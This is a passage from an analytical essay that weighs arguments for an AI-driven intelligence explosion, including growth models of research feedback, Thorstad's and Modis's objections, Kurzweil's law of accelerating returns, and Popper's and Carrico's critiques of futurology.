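Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Their slightly more general model is dA/dt = A^(1 − β)E^λ, where A is software quality and E is the amount of research work. The number λ measures how much more progress extra researchers make, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the rate at which better software has recently made training more efficient. After about 17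 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

The λ of 1.40 looks odd, because it means that twice as many researchers working at the same time make 2.6 times as much progress. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so λ is usually assumed to be at most 1, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Setting λ to 1 makes little difference, since with the same r the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The value of r matters far more. If r is at the bottom of the widest interval, each doubling would take three times as long as the one before.

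### Why an infinite explosion is unlikely

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found a different problem with such models. They treat improvement as continuous, as if every advance immediately made the researchers better. In practice somebody has to design, train and deploy the next system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

If the generation time has a minimum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the improvements are. Capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the rounds shorten towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. Ord gives an example from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined machines taking over the work of making faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes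 one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. But if the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, and capability is still finite at every date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. A system can rewrite the program around it in seconds, but improving the first stage of a model's training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He thinks automation would plausibly speed up the loop until it approached some minimum time. Growth would then continue exponentially at a much faster rate before levelling off at a limit.

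Even Kurzweil doubted that anything would become infinite. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Ord quotes, he preferred an equation in which growth is faster than exponential but finite at every date. He found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world".

### Thorstad's objections and the answers to them

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He says this claim starts out improbable, so its defenders need strong evidence. Fast growth often looks unstoppable while it lasts. For example, a well-known 1960 model fitted past world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

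Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. He also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more on research.

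This objection refutes one well-known argument for an explosion. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described a model in which machine intelligence grows a thousandfold within 18 months. To support the model's assumptions, he supposed that constant effort had produced past improvements roughly in line with Moore's law, but Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant.

The objection is much weaker against the argument from r, though, because r already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The semiconductor figures even support the defenders. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort increased eighteenfold, a little over four doublings, which puts r at about 5, well above 1. If better chips had increased the number of chip researchers in proportion, progress would have accelerated despite the fall in productivity.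 This estimate of r exaggerates the effect of researchers alone, because Bloom and colleagues measured spending, which also pays for equipment. Still, the most famous example of declining research productivity does not by itself count against an explosion.

Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long this can last. A small decline, compounded over many rounds, becomes a large one, and nobody has data on r for software hundreds of times better than today's. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, but disagree with Thorstad about how far AI systems will have improved by then.

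Thorstad next objects that a single bottleneck would be enough to delay self-improvement, whether it is an algorithm that nobody can improve much further or the need to build a factory. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays as it is, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. His arithmetic is correct, but Chan and colleagues calculate exactly this tenfold acceleration and would call it an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver ten years of progress every year, which he considers dangerously fast. Bottlenecks of this size therefore rule out infinite acceleration, but not the more modest claim that progress could become ten times faster.

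Computing power could be a much tighter bottleneck. AI researchers who work a hundred times faster still have to test their ideas on the same chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this problem in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they make the largest runs more effective to the same extent, so experiments have to grow to match.

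Whether a software explosion can happen depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Some methods that work well on small models work badly on large ones, so small tests may be a poor guide to how a method performs at scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to much larger ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that more data is needed. The possibility that small experiments teach too little is the most serious open objection to a software explosion, because it could prevent one even if r is well above 1.

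Thorstad's objection about physical limits is easier to answer. He points out that the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Defenders accept that limits exist but deny that human intelligence is close to them. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the maximum. Software can also improve without smaller transistors. Limits still matter for how an explosion would end. Ord lists several lower ceilings that AI systems might reach first, including the maximum performance of silicon chips or neural networks and gaps in the available training data.

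Finally, Thorstad questions how intelligence should be measured. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. If intelligence improves the same way, it could grow exponentially only if computing power grew even faster.

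Ord shows that part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength on a logarithmic scale, so a steady yearly rise in Elo rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is more correct. It helps the defenders that growth which reaches infinity at a definite date still does so on a logarithmic scale, though faster-than-exponential growth can look slower.

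But Thorstad's request for a definition has only partly been met. Most of the models measure efficiency, so in them better software means more researchers of the same ability. Ord says this describes a "labour explosion" and that an intelligence explosion still needs its own model. Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to combine gains in efficiency with gains in ability, and that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. The evidence on r therefore supports a possible explosion in the amount of research, but Good's claim that each machine would be more intelligent than the last has to rest on the separate observation that AI systems have kept becoming more capable.

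### The paper of September 2026

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026 through a programme on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge. Its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped to found modern machine learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. But several of them work for companies trying to automate AI research, so the paper's evidence deserves more weight than its authors' reputations.

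An intelligence explosion has been defined as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". This definition doesn't mention infinity or require superintelligence, although its proponents expect highly capable or superhuman systems to result. They concentrate on software because a better system can start helping with research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to manufacture and install.

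They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that took up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second, they estimate a workforce of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. But the calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and 20 million researchers would often get in one another's way.

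Chan and colleagues say that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching that point. Besides the doubts about r and computing power, they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow progress, and no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. AI systems can learn mathematics and programming from tasks whose answers a computer can check, but progress in biology may have to wait for slow laboratory work. Even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because people would still need to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations.

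News reports did not always keep this caution. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that the researchers say self-improving models "will" create an explosion, although in their paper they say it "could" happen. He adds later that they consider it far from certain.

The authors think that even the possibility justifies preparation, because an explosion could leave people too little time to respond to dangerous capabilities, lose them control of AI systems, or give a few people or states overwhelming power. They want governments to do three things:

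- Find out how far automation has gone. Companies could have to report how much of their research AI systems do and how fast those systems improve, and outside inspectors could work inside the companies.
- Prepare ways to slow or steer an explosion. Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, arrange to pause particular research in data centres, and negotiate agreements that other countries can verify. The authors warn that a government could abuse such powers to hold back every company except a favourite.
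- Help institutions to adapt. This includes writing emergency plans, strengthening defences against biological attacks and keeping checks on governments that use AI.

This argument differs greatly from Kurzweil's. He took the date of the Singularity from the growth of computing power and saw it as the continuation of a very old trend. He expected people to merge with their machines and presented this future as something to look forward to. Chan and colleagues set no date for an explosion, and their argument doesn't depend on new computers. They describe an explosion as a break with the fairly steady progress of recent years, and they ask governments for the means to delay it.

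Some of the older idea survives, however. They extend a recent trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The benefits they mention include medical cures and building materials atom by atom, which Kurzweil also promised. In a note at the end, they speculate that AI could help to develop brain implants that let people think much faster.

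## Accelerating change and claims of inevitability

Kurzweil's version of the Singularity is the easiest to read as ideology, because he derives it from a law that he thinks governs all of history. Under this law, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, evolution speeds up exponentially, and technology continues the process that began with biology.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, builds the law up in steps:

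1. Each stage of evolution produces better methods, and these help to create the next stage. Progress therefore gets faster.
2. As a process becomes more effective, more resources go into it. Cheaper computers attract more customers, for example, and their money pays for more research. The growth rate itself then rises, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.
3. Every particular method, or "paradigm", has limits. Its progress follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off once engineers have used up the method's potential.
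4. Engineers then switch to a new paradigm. One S-curve takes over from another, and together they form an exponential.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which spanned five paradigms: mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and something else to replace it.

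This is a reasonable generalisation about one industry. Engineers really did replace an exhausted technique four times, although four successes don't guarantee a fifth.

Kurzweil then extends his argument from computing to progress as a whole. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (A rate that doubles exactly every ten years gives about 15,000, but he also expects the doublings to speed up.) Unlike calculations per second, however, a "year of progress" isn't a measurable unit, because nobody knows how to add up advances as different as the steam engine and the theory of relativity.

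In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil extends the curve of accelerating change in both directions and divides the history of the universe into six epochs. Atoms hold information in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third and technology in the fourth. The fifth begins with the Singularity, when people merge with their machines. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy into the best possible computer, until it saturates the universe. Kurzweil isn't sure how long this will take, because it depends on whether anything can get around the speed-of-light limit.

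To connect the early epochs with computers, Kurzweil plots the time from each major event to the next. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic scales, the points form a fairly straight line.

### From trend to destiny

Kurzweil's language becomes more deterministic as the scale grows. When he writes about chips, he says that a method produces growth until engineers exhaust it. In the prologue to his book, he calls the future of civilisation "a destiny we have come to refer to as the Singularity", and he ends his account of the sixth epoch by calling it the ultimate destiny of the universe. His trend across forty-nine calculating machines shows what people have done so far, which can't establish that an outcome will arrive whatever they do. Carrico objects to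 the same shift from progress to destiny.

Kurzweil takes for granted that the Singularity will come and leaves open only what people will do with it. He says it will also make people better at destroying things, so its full story "has not yet been written". He is just as confident in his 2024 sequel. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025) describes a dialogue in the sequel where a sceptic called Cassandra asks whether he really expects a neural network with enough processing power to exceed all human capabilities by 2029. He replies, "Correct." Sarosiek thinks Kurzweil includes Cassandra only to dismiss her doubts, and that his law of accelerating returns has become a "doctrine of faith".

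In 1983, Vinge was certain that the Singularity would come. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report his view that the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" but that this was "not important". A spectator can predict that Deep Blue will win a chess game without knowing its moves, but only because the spectator knows it is a strong player. Vinge needed a comparable reason to expect the Singularity. He added one in 1993, when he argued that people have so much to gain from superhuman machines that they will compete to build them. That is a claim about human motives, and governments or companies could prove it wrong by agreeing to stop.

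Fisher and Severini call people who think AI must transform society "strong transformationalists", and they put Vinge and Kurzweil in this group. "Weak transformationalists" think a transformation is likely. Bostrom, for example, thought it depended on two conditions: that present trends continue and that superintelligence is technically possible. He thought both would probably hold but that neither was guaranteed.

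*Googling the Future*, a critique of Kurzweil, accuses him of mistaking temporary and local trends for a metaphysical principle, and of devaluing people's ability to shape technology. This criticism seems right about claims of "destiny", but the paper goes too far when it calls technological forecasting in general essentially fraudulent. Forecasts of chip performance were good for decades, although the industry helped make them accurate by treating Moore's law as a target.

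### Henry Adams and the year 2025

Nearly a century before Kurzweil's book, the American historian Henry Adams calculated when human thought would reach its limit. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dated 1 January 1909, was included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, in which ice turns to water and water to steam, and applied it to history. He argued that thought had passed from a Religious Phase to a Mechanical Phase in about 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and that electricity and radium seemed to be pushing it into another phase around 1900. He estimated that the power available to society had doubled ten times during the nineteenth century, a thousandfold increase.

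Adams then supposed that each phase lasts the square root of the length of the one before, measured in years. The Religious Phase had lasted 90,000 years and the Mechanical Phase 300, so an Electric Phase would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917. An "Ethereal Phase" of about four years would follow and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted another century, the limit would come in about 2025 instead. Adams preferred the earlier date to the later one, which looks striking now, but he thought the difference hardly mattered.

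Adams's result depends on his counting in years, so his rule cannot be a law of nature. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the same rule applied to months gives an Electric Phase of only five years. Thought would then have reached its limit in 1905, more than three years before Adams finished the essay.

Adams may not have meant all this literally. Burich (1987) argues that Adams loved paradox and that historians have misread his mixture of physics and history. Adams also left open what the limit would be like. Thought might settle into an indefinitely long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces. But he assumed that some outside attraction drew thought from phase to phase by a law with which people's wishes "had no conscious relation". Kurzweil needs much the same assumption to claim that his trend is inevitable.

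### What early data can show

Even a trend that fits the data perfectly may be about to end. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period equals 2^t after t periods. The logistic curve 1,000/(1 + 999 × 2^−t), a standard S-curve, also starts at 1 and almost doubles each period at first, but it has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Periods | Exponential | Logistic with ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
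| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods, the exponential and logistic curves differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in most historical data. After ten, they differ by a factor of two, but by then the logistic is halfway to its ceiling. If the ceiling were a million, the logistic would reach 1,023 after ten periods, and the two curves would still look the same. No one can therefore tell from early data whether growth will stop or how high it will go.

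Sceptics face this problem too, because the fact that every exponential ends doesn't show that a particular one will end soon. To estimate a ceiling, you need to know what limits the growth, as the number of people in the world limits the number of internet users. Kurzweil tried to estimate the ceiling for computing from physics, by working out how much matter and energy a calculation requires. He concluded that computers could still become trillions of times more cost-effective. This is better evidence than the shape of a curve, though engineers may not find the improvements that physics permits.

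*The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) rejects Kurzweil's claim that we are reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes explosive, because an exponential has no knee. It grows by the same percentage in every period, and the apparent bend moves when you change the vertical scale of the graph. People living at any point on the curve would see a flat past and a steep climb ahead.

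In his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", the writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's use of exponential growth. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that he was comparing the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. This answers the complaint about infinity but doesn't supply a date, because a smooth exponential curve has no point that marks a horizon either.

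### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had picked events to fit a straight line. He replied that the same line appears when he combines fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Most of those lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected them for his own articles. He considers them weak evidence. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had sent him a list without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. Another list was Modis's own guesses, and one came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet with its own dates. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others.

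Even fifteen independent lists could share a bias, because people know more about recent events and think them more important. If a historian picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's kind of graph. A historian in 1500 who picked events the same way would have drawn the same line, with events crowded just before 1500.

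The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also questioned which events belong on such a list. In the Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, he asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" and complained that he put the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, on the same curve as modern inventions "as if these were all of a kind". A different count can reverse the trend. According to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner found that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. The article is hostile to the Singularity but describes Huebner as about as "kooky" as Kurzweil.

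Boyer's list also included future milestones. In the first, human activities devastate other species and the environment, and in the next, humans disappear. Kurzweil used only the milestones from the past.

### Modis against Kurzweil

Modis agrees that milestones have come faster and faster, but he thinks they follow an S-curve that is about to flatten. He assumes that all major milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by another after 25 years therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 50. He calculates complexity entirely from the gaps between milestones and never measures it separately.

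Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, compares an exponential with a logistic curve. Both fit his milestones about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest one. The exponential forecasts new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic forecasts the next in 2033 and the following one in 2078. Modis had seen no new milestone as important as the internet or nuclear energy, and took this as support for the logistic.

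Modis soon changed his mind about the milestones. His *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, fourteen years later than the exponential curve predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic curve did. He now expects the next milestone in about 2050. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the events in his new data, which he checked and edited. He also cites a high correlation coefficient as a sign that his curve fits well, although in 2006 he had criticised Kurzweil for relying on that statistic.

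Modis and Kurzweil argued directly in the 2012 book of essays that Eden co-edited. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis claimed that all natural growth follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, and gave American GDP, Moore's law and the number of internet users as examples of trends that were already slowing. Kurzweil replied that he had made the point about S-curves himself. He said his law covers the capacity and price of information technology, measured in something like calculations per second per dollar, and does not apply to GDP. He added that the number of people doing anything, including using the internet, is bound to level off.

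Kurzweil added that software had improved as well as hardware. In one example, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000.

Modis responded to the chain of S-curves by arguing that they fit inside a larger S-curve, which levels off too. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but he accepts that physics sets a final limit, so they disagree about how far away the ceiling is. Modis's estimates of the ceiling are not convincing. In 2006 he judged where world population, American oil production and Moore's law each had a "knee", and concluded that growth after the knee is always less than a hundredfold, even though he had just explained that exponentials don't have knees.

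Modis correctly predicted that internet growth would flatten, but he was wrong about when and where, which shows how badly an S-curve can mislead. *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005) found growth slowing everywhere, with 68% of people online in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. He declared the boom over and said that significant growth in the rest of the world was a couple of decades away. By 2023, about 93% of Americans were online, according to *America's Internet Plateau* (2026). APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) puts the worldwide total at around 6 billion out of 8.3 billion people. Even if every American and European is online, nearly 5 billion users live elsewhere, about two-thirds of the population there.

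Kurzweil has the stronger argument about computers, but only because he defends a much narrower law. If the law covers only the price and capacity of information technology, the first mammals and the invention of agriculture are no evidence for it, and it doesn't imply that intelligence will fill the universe. He also needs to say in advance which measures are basic. Otherwise he can dismiss any trend that levels off as one the law doesn't cover.

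### Popper on laws, trends and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally against "historicism", his term for the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

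Kurzweil could reply that he predicts how fast technology will improve, not what the discoveries will be. An economist can forecast that computing will be cheaper in two years without inventing the next chip. This reply works well for prices but less well for the merging of people with machines or the end of ageing, which depend on particular discoveries that may be impossible or much harder than he thinks.

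Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds wherever its conditions hold, so scientists can test it on many cases. A trend is a fact about one series of events, and it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Life on Earth has evolved once, as far as we know, so nobody can test a law of its overall direction on a second case. Kurzweil describes a mechanism, but it works only while people keep paying for research and finding new paradigms. Stated with those conditions, his claim is an ordinary forecast, and people can change the outcome by changing the conditions.

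Popper also distinguishes prophecy from technological prediction. A prophecy describes an event that nobody can prevent, such as a coming typhoon, while a technological prediction tells people how to get a result, such as reinforcing a shelter so that it survives the typhoon. In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, Silcox places the Singularity in a "border zone" between the two. People would produce it by their own ingenuity, as they do shelters, but it also marks the permanent limits of what they can understand. Silcox uses fiction by Iain M. Banks and Bruce Sterling to explore what life among cleverer machines might be like. He concludes that imagining it takes even more scepticism about our understanding of history than Popper had.

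Whether the Singularity is ideology or a hypothesis probably depends on the specific claim. Claims about it include the technological prediction that progress will speed up if engineers automate AI research, and the prophecy that the universe will wake up.

In "Singular Simplicity", a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann accused singularitarians of sloppy reasoning and wishful thinking. He also made a moral objection, that they had let extrapolation draw their moral imagination into speculation. A year earlier, he had described how this happens in discussions of nanotechnology. A writer says that if some remote possibility came true, then a consequence would follow that demands attention now, and by the end of the sentence readers have forgotten the "if". His objection is fair when the "if" has disappeared, as it has in talk of destiny, but it doesn't show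 that people should ignore every remote possibility, because some precautions take decades to prepare.

### Arguments without a law of history

None of this refutes the argument for an intelligence explosion. Good's version doesn't require a general acceleration, Chalmers's holds only in the absence of defeaters, and the economists' depends on the returns to research, which people can measure again as AI systems do more of the work. All three predict what would happen under certain conditions, which doesn't require a theory of where history is going.

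In his comment on Modis's 2012 essay, Vinge wrote that the critical question is how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. A flattening curve of milestones doesn't show what those requirements are or whether progress will meet them.

The curve-fitting problem also applies when someone puts a date on the explosion. Chan and colleagues' estimate of mid-2028 for months-long research projects rests on a trend of only a few years, which could be the early part of an S-curve. If the trend flattens, their date will be wrong, but the feedback loop could still start later.

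## Dale Carrico's critique of futurology

Modis and Kurzweil disagree about where the curve is heading, but both think people can learn about the future from such curves. Dale Carrico thinks the curves are mostly evidence about the people who draw them. He treats futurology as a kind of writing with its own conventions, customers and politics.

Carrico taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley. On his blog, *Amor Mundi*, he spent years arguing with transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. He called them "Robot Cultists" and the superintelligence they hoped for the "Robot God". Another critic of transhumanism, writing in The New Atlantis, thought the label ill-advised because the cult comparison was mostly wrong and repeating it made Carrico sound as insular as his targets.

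Carrico was closer to the futurists he criticized than his language suggests. He is a science-fiction fan who asked why anyone needs Yudkowsky when they could read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom co-founded, republished Carrico's *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007). In *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude* (2008), the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon said he knew of no opponent who understood transhumanism better.

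*Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013) is the fullest short statement of the critique. Carrico draws seven distinctions and says that futurologists could not keep their arguments coherent if they kept all seven in mind. Four of the distinctions matter most for the Singularity.

### Technologies, progress and destiny

Carrico first argues that there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular devices and techniques. At any moment, people are using some, repairing some, seeking investors for some and throwing some away. Clothes are a technology too, but nobody who says that technology is accelerating is talking about them. Carrico quotes the futurist Jamais Cascio's joke that technology is anything invented since you turned 13.

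Carrico calls the idea of technology advancing by itself a myth in Barthes's sense. He accepts that some research programmes "seem to be accelerating for now", while others slow down, stall or disappear.

He similarly argues that progress is always progress towards some end, such as equality or a higher GDP. People disagree about ends. For example, training children to do well in compulsory exams could make them less critical and less sociable. Anyone who calls this "enhancement" has assumed that everybody agrees about what matters more. Carrico borrows a warning from C. S. Lewis, who wrote in *The Abolition of Man* that "Man's power" over nature is really a power that some people hold and may keep from others.

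People treat progress as destiny when they stop saying what it is for and claim that it will come anyway. Carrico lists earlier promises of this sort, including nuclear electricity too cheap to meter and the paperless office. The most telling is that automation would bring prosperity and leisure to everyone. Productivity did rise, but the gains went mainly to the rich, which Carrico attributes to political causes, namely weak unions and taxes that were not progressive enough.

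### Superlative futurism and the translation scheme

According to Carrico, mainstream futurology appears in World Bank reports, think-tank papers and TED talks. Its practitioners claim to find trends and then sketch scenarios. He considers these scenarios an inferior form of science fiction, with settings but no plot or characters, so readers must imagine themselves into them. He adds that their usual purpose is to sell something.

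Superlative futurism goes further and promises superintelligence, near-immortality and unlimited abundance. Carrico thinks its authors take over ordinary practical concerns and inflate them until they resemble the attributes of God:

| Practical concern | Superlative version | Divine attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Network security and usable software | Superintelligence | Omniscience |
| Medical research and access to health care | Supercapacitation, including enhancement, near-immortality and uploading minds to computers | Omnipotence |
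| Welfare policy | Superabundance, through limitless energy or tiny machines that can make anything | Perfect benevolence |

Carrico had worked out an earlier version in a 2007 blog post, *A Superlative Schema*. There he explains that the practical concern column gives the superlative promise whatever sense it has, and the divine attribute column gives it its emotional force. He also points out that theologians never reconciled the divine attributes, since a God who knows everything in advance seems unable to act differently. He says people with godlike technology would still be finite and would still need one another.

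Carrico puts warnings of disaster in the same category. On a page of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he describes singularitarians as expecting a Robot God that may be friendly or unfriendly "but either way will end human history". In his 2013 essay, he adds that conservatives who oppose enhancement in the name of nature tend to believe the futurists' boasts. Lewis, for instance, feared future "Conditioners" who could remake human nature completely.

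In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), Carrico explains why he studies these movements despite their small membership. He compares them to Ayn Rand's novels, which can help a reader understand free-market politics even if the politicians in power have never read them. He thinks the assumptions behind respectable views are easier to see in their extreme versions.

Carrico also argues that singularitarians form a social group as well as hold a theory. He says they join organisations, pay dues and use their arguments to show where they belong. He asks whether Bostrom's papers should count partly as ideology and promotion, given that Bostrom helped found transhumanist organisations. In the same passage he says it is "obviously best" to judge arguments on their merits, which concedes a good deal to those who treat the Singularity as a hypothesis.

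### Why he distrusts trends and timelines

Carrico uses "futurity" for the openness of the present. People who share a world want and know different things, so nobody can say what they will do together. He takes this idea from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that every birth brings someone into the world who may start something new. He uses "The Future" for a picture that one group draws now from its own hopes and fears. Carrico (2016) later summed this up as "Every futurism is a retro-futurism." For example, 1950s pictures of the year 2000 often showed a housewife who had a robot but was still in charge of the kitchen.

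This is why Carrico dislikes trends. He writes that people piece a trend together afterwards and then talk as if they had seen it from above, or from the future. He calls trends "prescriptions masquerading as descriptions". A magazine that announces a trend for wide trousers, for example, is trying to get people to buy them. He accepts some kinds of prediction, because every proper discipline builds models of how things behave under various conditions, and these help people plan. But he considers a trend more of a story than a model.

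For the same reason, Carrico refuses to argue about dates. If two people dispute whether a motorway will open in 2030 or 2040, both assume it will be built, and a resident who wants to stop it gains nothing by joining in. Carrico makes this point about machine intelligence in posts quoted at length in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*. If anything like it ever arrived, he says, it would come out of many small struggles over everyday technical questions. He argues that futurologists "squabbling in the abstract" years in advance about which future is likely would not clarify any of them.

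Carrico gives another reason in *achievement of superlative futurology* (2009), where he doubts that superlative aims are goals at all. "Let's live for thousands of years" doesn't include any practical steps, so he thinks people say it mainly to show that they belong to a group. In his view, people who ask when it will happen are misreading a statement of faith as a plan.

Carrico's refusal to debate when a Singularity might arrive is hard to keep up. He wants people to concentrate on technologies that are "actually-emerging" and "proximately upcoming", but they can't decide what is upcoming without a view about timing. Even if they don't care to debate the date of a Singularity, they need to know when new technologies will start to affect them.

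An anonymous reader of *A Superlative Schema* gave a sharper example. To weigh saving the lives of five-year-olds against saving those of fifty-year-olds, you need to estimate how long each group will live. A substantial chance that medicine will let today's children live for a thousand years would favour saving the children. Carrico replied that he wasn't against foresight, but wanted it to start from the present and allow for many possible outcomes. That is sensible advice, but it leaves open how much weight to give the chance of a thousand-year life.

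### Testing the argument

Carrico doesn't set his case out in steps. A fair reconstruction has five premises:

1. Only particular technologies exist, so there is no single thing called technology that could accelerate.
2. What becomes of each technology depends on political choices, so no outcome is inevitable.
3. Trends are stories that recommend a future, and they don't predict one.
4. The superlative aims get their sense from ordinary policy and their appeal from theology, and have no further content.
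5. Talk about these aims distorts decisions that people have to make now.

He concludes that people should study the Singularity as a symptom of present hopes and fears, and should not debate when it will come.

Carrico is right that technology as a whole doesn't accelerate. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, while computing has become vastly cheaper. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's prediction of 20,000 years of progress in one century. It doesn't apply to Good's argument, which needs only one feedback loop in AI research, and Carrico accepts that particular research programmes can speed up. His objection would apply to the further claim that a faster loop in software will speed up everything else.

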